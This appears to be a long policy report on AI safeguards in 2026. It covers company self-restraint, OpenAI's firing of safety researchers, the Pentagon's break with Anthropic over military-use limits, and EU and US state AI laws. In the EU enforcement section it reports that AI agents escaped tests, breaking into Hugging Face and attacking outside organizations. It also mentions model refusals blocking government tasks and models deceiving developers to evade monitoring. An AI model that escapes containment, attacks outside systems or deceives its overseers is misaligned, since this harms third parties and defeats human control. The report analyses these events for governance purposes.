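AI companies release new models several times a year, so they play this game repeatedly. Suppose each company keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A company that drops it first gains an extra 20 in that round but loses 20 in every later round, because both companies then earn 40 instead of 60. It ends up no better off if it values each round at least 50% as much as the one before. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, that threshold rises to about 71%, so secrecy makes cooperation harder.

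Cooperation also depends on companies expecting to keep competing with one another. A company that believes the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead has little reason to care about future cooperation. The threshold that Anthropic met in November may therefore mark a period when companies have less reason to keep their safeguards, even though those safeguards matter more.

Reputation can work like a fine. If dropping the safeguard cost a company 25 in lost customers and recruits, it would earn 55 by dropping it alone and would prefer to keep it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar effect in hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested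 in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and recruits can respond only to practices they can see. But the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

That autumn, Anthropic's informal practice was stricter than its written policy, which the simple game would not predict. Amodei revealed on November 30 that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted the delay, and the policy does not appear to have required it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training a model that advances the state of the art,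 it will now wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable.

It is less clear how much the company gave up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company continued. Lifland expected a larger effect from the 14-day wait, which could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. But the company calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

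In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are not enough and wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In the game, a company willing to keep a safeguard has good reason to want a law that makes its rivals keep it too.

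Employees can notice long before customers do that their company has dropped a safeguard. They can object, resign or tell someone outside the company, and a company that depends on them may decide that cutting a safeguard isn't worth the trouble. This works only if employees feel free to speak.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three violated its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that talking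 to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to the manner of communication. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share something the employer had a right to keep secret. If OpenAI's account is correct, the three went beyond what any reasonable norm of candor would cover, but if Korbak's is correct, OpenAI punished people for following that norm.

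In either case, the dispute shows why such a norm is fragile. Companies put their confidentiality rules in writing but often rely on shared expectations about how frank employees should be with an evaluator. When the two conflict, the employer interprets both and can fire people. Even employees who take no side in the dispute may become more cautious. If they can't tell what is allowed, the safest choice is to tell the evaluator less, and METR can't tell how much they leave out.

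Anthropic has put part of this norm in writing. It promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy, and promises to protect the people who make them. Its outside reviewers can publish criticism if they don't reveal confidential information. These commitments don't specify exactly what an employee may share with an evaluator, but a company and an evaluator could agree on a list in advance. Such a list would have protected the three researchers if they had kept to it, and otherwise would have made OpenAI's accusation much easier to check.

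## Company limits on military use of AI

A developer's safety framework governs its own work, but a limit on military use also restricts a customer, who can buy from another supplier instead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each ruled out some military uses of their AI. Google and OpenAI later voluntarily dropped their broadest bans. Anthropic refused in early 2026 to give up its last two limits, and the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier.

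### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

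The pledge had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. But Project Maven continued with other contractors and grew into Palantir's Maven targeting system.

On February 4, 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. In the new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, but it no longer rules out weapons.

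Pichai ran Google when it made the pledge and when it dropped it, so a change of leader cannot explain the reversal. Competition probably explains more of it, since Google cited it and its rivals were already selling to the military. The employees who had won the pledge had also lost influence. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Still, the pledge lasted more than six years, even though only staff and public opinion could enforce it.

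### OpenAI's narrower ban

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company then deleted those words but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. It explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

That was a fair objection to the old wording, which would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to schedule appointments. But outsiders could more easily check compliance with the old ban. A journalist can often find out whether the military is a customer, but needs inside knowledge to tell whether a particular use causes harm.

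OpenAI's military work grew quickly after that. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On February 27, 2026, the same day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified systems.

### "Any lawful use"

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic its own agreement, worth up to $200 million, in July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Only the contract imposed these two limits. Anthropic could not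 see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the same two. Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. For example, using a model to combine location and shopping records that anyone can buy could reveal far more about a person than any one record does.

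On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services. The instruction was guidance and needed only his signature. Liang took it to imply that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first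 implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

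### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's main argument is that the president and Congress, whom voters elect and can remove, should decide how the country fights, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives. On this view, a company that supplies one component should not be able to forbid a lawful military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes this case and adds that a supplier's power to withhold or condition access is an operational risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals case.

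Michael also told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming swarm of drones can't wait for a company to answer a call. Even if no call were required, officers might hesitate over an unusual mission if they were unsure whether the contract allowed it.

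Another concern is that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon will also keep needing new versions. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). The Pentagon therefore can't tell from testing today's model whether Anthropic will build its own moral judgments into the next one.

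Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular operation and had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company cannot alter Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it on its own systems, and the department tests each new version before using it. The only example of refusals that the government cited repeatedly involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The company also presented its limits as a judgment about its product, much as an engine maker might refuse to approve an engine for a kind of aircraft in which it had never tested that engine.

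The government's argument is a strong reason to buy from another supplier, and no one in the case disputed its right to do that. It is a much weaker reason to stop a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. No US statute requires a human to control an autonomous weapon, and the most specific rules are in the Pentagon's own directive. A supplier that accepts any lawful use is therefore largely accepting whatever the department decides to allow itself, within the laws of war.

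### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic (2026) distinguished in its appeal brief. The California case concerned the older law, which covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. The other case, filed directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, concerned a 2018 law that more broadly covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

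On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which she noted left only its distrust of Anthropic as its justification. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely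 to appeal.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks of using Claude against those of doing without it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion. At the May hearing she had called it "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

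Both courts used the timing of events to decide whether the Pentagon had punished speech. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprinted the passage in which he wrote, "The nub of this dispute was contractual." Lin pointed out that the limits had been in force for two years while officials praised the company, and that the Pentagon acted only after the dispute became public. But Amodei's final refusal was also his public statement, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. Michael's memo justifying the designation mentions both the contract terms and Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

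On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions pointed to different threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had apparently not answered. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

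For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those supplied by contractors. If the designation stands, a company that insists on a limit will risk losing both its own defense contracts and its role in other companies' defense contracts.

### Can OpenAI's contract outlast a new policy?

The day after its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it had kept three "red lines", two of which matched Anthropic's limits, and that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

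How long that limit lasts depends on which version of the policy it refers to. Suppose a future secretary rewrites the department's policies so that they no longer require human control over a certain kind of drone. If the contract refers to the policy in force when it was signed, OpenAI can still object to use without human control. If it refers to whatever policy currently applies, the secretary can permit that use without OpenAI's consent by signing the new text, so the contractual limit is no more durable than the department's policy.

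OpenAI says that the contract locks in today's standards. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, wrote that "applicable law" was intended to mean the law at the time of signing. But the published wording doesn't achieve this, because the sentence on human control has no date. The only date in the weapons passage is January 25, 2023, the date of Directive 3000.09, and it appears in a separate sentence about testing.

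Howard and Versweyveld (2026) reached the same conclusion from case law in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They argue that courts judge whether a use is lawful when it happens, unless the contract clearly says otherwise. In one of their examples, a railroad settled a couple's injury claim in 1871 by giving them free passes for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled that the railroad no longer had to honor the couple's. Companies that want to avoid this can ask for a "freezing clause", which fixes the law as of the signing date. Howard and Versweyveld found none in the published terms and doubted that one would bind the US government.

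The railroad case is less decisive for a Pentagon directive than for an act of Congress, because the railroad had no control over the new law, while the Pentagon is a party to OpenAI's contract and writes the policy itself. OpenAI and the Pentagon could have copied the 2023 requirements into the agreement, since government contracts routinely cite dated versions of technical standards. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), another case that Howard and Versweyveld discuss, the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress took away accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings banks. So even if the rules change, a clear promise can still support at least a claim for money. OpenAI's published terms contain no such promise, though the unpublished parts might.

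Even tying the clause to the rules in force when OpenAI signed it might not help much. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, not human control, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the clause prohibited very little even then. A clause that follows changes in the rules can also become stricter. If Congress passed a law requiring human control, the clause would automatically include that requirement.

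The surveillance terms show how the two sides could have written a stronger limit on weapons. On March 2, OpenAI announced an added term that forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" to watch Americans inside the United States. The term also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. The words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" leave some room for argument, but the limit stays in force even if the Pentagon changes a policy. A similar term on weapons would have named the decisions that a person must make.

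OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. Cloud-only supply would rule out a drone that keeps fighting after it loses its radio link, but a model in a data center could still choose targets for a drone with a working connection. The filters could catch some of these uses, so OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had.

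### Trump's terms for AI suppliers

Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, could weaken those technical safeguards. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also ensure that companies cannot significantly change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI has said it keeps "full discretion" over its filters and can update them, which sounds like the kind of power the memorandum prohibits. The Pentagon might accept filters it has approved, but then OpenAI could not tighten them without permission.

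The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. The instruction also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. An agency can terminate a contract for default, which means the supplier is at fault and may have to pay for a replacement, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can allow exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency reportedly had a national security need for Anthropic's technology.

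Nguyen and Horowitz described the termination order as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. The text leaves unclear whether negotiating for a limit counts as a "pattern of conduct", and one refusal might not be enough. But a cautious supplier will probably not want to take the risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

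A later president could withdraw NSPM-11 with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's memorandum, but contracts that agencies sign under it would remain in force until they expired or the parties changed them. Contracts could therefore make the removal of safeguards more durable too.

### What Anthropic's refusal achieved

The Pentagon still had a supplier after Anthropic's refusal because OpenAI signed on the same day. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all won similar Pentagon agreements in July 2025. Any one of them can make the others' refusals ineffective by accepting a use they reject. If each had an independent 50% chance of refusing a particular use, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time.

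The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Claude reportedly helped organize attacks on Iran the day after Trump's order. A supplier's refusal can at least delay a use until the military installs a substitute, and a supplier with a clearly better model can hold out longer. In April the government was still discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company.

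The refusal also made a private negotiation public. OpenAI published its terms within a day and strengthened the surveillance language two days later. It also told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Similar staff pressure had produced Google's pledge, but this time employees were backing a competitor. In June, several Democrats in Congress introduced bills on military AI. Some of this might have happened anyway, but the public had learned little about such contracts before.

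Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and that more than a hundred business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic supplied these figures as a litigant, and Lin's orders limited the damage, but a smaller company might still have given in.

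A contract gives a norm a second decision-maker, as codification does, although here it is the customer. It also creates someone with a legal right to complain. How much that helps depends on the wording and on what the supplier can see:

| | Google's 2018 pledge | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | Google alone | Both sides together, though the Pentagon can stop buying | Both sides together, or probably the Pentagon alone by changing its policy |
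| Who would notice a breach? | Employees who knew about the project | Mainly the Pentagon | OpenAI, if its filters or staff detect the use |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody legally; staff can protest or resign | Anthropic, under the contract | OpenAI, which can end the contract |

Anthropic never agreed to the Pentagon's demand to delete its limits, but they no longer had any effect once the Pentagon stopped using Claude. A contract covers only one supplier's product, so the military can escape a limit by changing suppliers. It could not escape a statute that way, because the same limit would apply to whichever company won the work.

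## Binding AI laws under the same pressures

A statute covers every supplier, but only after it takes effect, and only if someone enforces it. The European Union's rules on human oversight of AI in hiring, lending and policing were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them until December 2027. Colorado's legislature delayed its AI law and then replaced it before it took effect. California's law on safety frameworks took effect on time, but its maximum fine is one-tenth of what an earlier draft proposed.

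### What the EU requires of overseers

The AI Act became EU law in August 2024. Its most detailed human-oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps police assess evidence. It does not cover military AI. Under Article 14, the provider (usually the developer) must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

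- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The deployer, the organization using the system, has separate duties under Article 26. An employer that buys a program to rank applicants must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the program. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and it must suspend the program if it presents a serious risk.

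An inspector could check most of this, for instance by asking a recruiter to overrule a ranking. That makes Article 14 more specific than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But it sets no minimum time for each decision, so someone who approves 300 rankings an hour could still have the training, authority and stop button. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border agencies.

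### Sixteen more months

The amendment that postponed these duties, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review, and AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery has until August 2, 2028. The law firm Cobalt cites unfinished technical standards and official guidelines as a practical reason for the delay. Without them, companies would have had to guess what inspectors would accept. Delays in preparing these documents were therefore enough to postpone the duties.

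Some effects of the delay could outlast it. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in early 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for as long as its maker doesn't change the design significantly.

The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models.

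No single leader could have made these changes. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree. The public procedure took eight months, but both agreed. Postponement is easier to accept than repeal because nobody has to argue against human oversight itself.

### The Commission's first cases

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale risks, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. It can also fine a company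 just for refusing to answer or blocking an evaluation, a lawyer told The Next Web.

The first cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October. The power to compel answers already matters, because companies can choose what to include in a voluntary one.

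Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that both escapes happened during that kind of work. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", although a test that reached the real world by accident may not count as such testing. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will offer little protection against a loss of control before release, when developers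 know least about a model.

Politics could also affect enforcement, because the Commission can decline to open a case without amending the Act. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, The Next Web reported.

### Three states make companies keep their own promises

California, New York and Illinois have given legal force to the safety frameworks that developers wrote for themselves. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the same model. All three define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models using more than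 a certain amount of computing power.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages from January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, and employees can sue | None in the act | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

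Only each state's attorney general can seek these fines. A company that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law, which was not the case under the Seoul commitments or the White House pledges.

The company still writes the framework, which is the weak point. Suppose it has promised a month of outside testing before every release, and a rival is about to overtake it. The attorney general can sue if it skips the tests, but the company can first rewrite the promise to require only a week. In all three states, it would then only have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, without needing outside approval. The publication duty covers only a "material modification", which SB 53 does not define, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. An Illinois auditor would check whether the company followed the new text, but would not have to judge whether the old one was better.

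Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its broad promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework for legal compliance, so a promise that appears only in their voluntary policies may not be enforceable as part of that framework. The companies could still be fined for materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

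Developers would find it harder to escape EU law by rewriting their own policies, because the AI Act itself requires them to reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and most leading Western developers except Meta have signed it, according to Euronews (2026). If one of them weakened its safety framework, the European Commission could still find its safeguards inadequate.

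### What the state laws miss

The state laws cover a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But they define a critical incident so narrowly that last summer's escapes probably would not have counted. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins anyway, so on this point the companies' practice went further than the statutes.

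SB 53's whistleblower rules have a similar gap. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. If a covered employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. The list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, so the law would not obviously protect someone in the position that Korbak describes at OpenAI.

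Legislators weakened or removed some of the strongest provisions. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A California State Assembly committee reported that an earlier draft had also required yearly audits from 2030. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York reduced its maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million before the law took effect.

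These fines are tiny for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or $1 million every 40 minutes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion that year, or $1 million every 80 seconds. The maximum EU fine would be about $390 million for OpenAI and $12 billion for Alphabet.

If postponing a release by a week cost OpenAI 1% of that week's revenue, the loss would be about $2.5 million, more than any first fine under the state laws. As in the two-company game, a fine that small would not deter the company. But fines could add up over several violations, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine by driving away customers and recruits.

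### Colorado's replacement

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, its AI Act. The act targeted discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked for changes. The legislature delayed the start from February to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Then x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to block the law. The state's attorney general joined the company in a motion to delay enforcement, and the court granted it.

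On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a narrower replacement that both chambers had passed by overwhelming majorities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the risk-management programs and impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain an unfavorable result within 30 days. Vought did almost the reverse with the federal memorandum, keeping the testing and dropping the notices.

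The human-review provision is better than one might expect from a retreat. A person turned down for a job can ask for a "meaningful" review by a trained reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision, looks at the relevant evidence and does not simply defer to the software. Few of the other rules described so far define human review as carefully. But the provision applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only the attorney general can enforce it.

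The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the court delays it. The order that suspended enforcement of the original act also suspends enforcement of the replacement until two weeks after the court rules on x.AI's planned request for an injunction.

### Override from Washington

The federal government can also override a state law. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

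In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, criticized Colorado's act in particular, and told his advisers to draft a federal law to replace state rules. But a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order, so he still needs Congress or the courts. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law replacing the state rules.

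The California Legislature left an easier way around SB 53, because the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon could conceivably write a secrecy term into such a contract that prevents the developer from reporting an incident to California. Only the Pentagon and the developer would have to agree to it, and the public might never see the contract.

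A federal law that overrode state AI laws could strengthen oversight by setting stricter standards for the whole country. It could also spare companies from following several state laws. But if Congress canceled the state laws before working out the details of the federal one, there could be a gap like the one after Trump withdrew NSM-25.

### Four ways to lose a binding rule

These cases show that a rule can stop working in four different ways:

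| | Who has to act | What happens to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Usually the legislature that passed it | Removed or replaced | Colorado's 2024 act |
| Postponement | The same legislature, or sometimes a court | Unchanged, but without effect for now | The EU's high-risk duties |
| Override | A higher level of government | Still on the books, but unenforceable | Attempted against state AI laws |
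| Non-enforcement | The enforcer alone | Fully in force | New York City's hiring law |

Of the ways to weaken a binding law, not enforcing it requires the fewest people and no announcement. This is also how the Pentagon's civilian-protection center could lose most of its staff while its statute stayed in force.

New York City's law on hiring software shows that a binding rule may produce little visible compliance. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. City enforcement was also lax. The city found one possible violation among 32 companies it reviewed, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 when they reexamined the same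 companies.

### Is it too early for binding rules?

One objection is that a law on AI will soon be out of date. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out while legislators were still debating the proposal, and they had to add rules for such models. The state laws could have the same problem, since they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models will fall outside the law.

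SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a state department to recommend updated definitions every year, though the legislature still has to adopt them. The law also lets companies choose their own tests, so it will not lock in an outdated one. That flexibility is hard to separate from the weakness described earlier, because it lets companies adopt easier tests as well as better ones.

Companies may also do only the minimum. The New York City law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that the law doesn't apply, and Wright and colleagues could not tell which. Some employers may keep a person nominally in charge just to avoid the audit. The state AI laws give companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises, since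 they can be fined for breaking the ones they make.

But under voluntary commitments, some companies don't comply even minimally, as the missing Seoul frameworks showed. A statute can at least require a framework, and better drafting can close some of the other loopholes. M-25-21, for example, covers systems even when a person oversees them.

The third objection is more troubling, because codifying a working norm might destroy the motivation behind it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this at ten daycare centers in Haifa, Israel (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centers roughly doubled, while the other four saw no such increase. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now treat the extra time as a service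 they were paying for.

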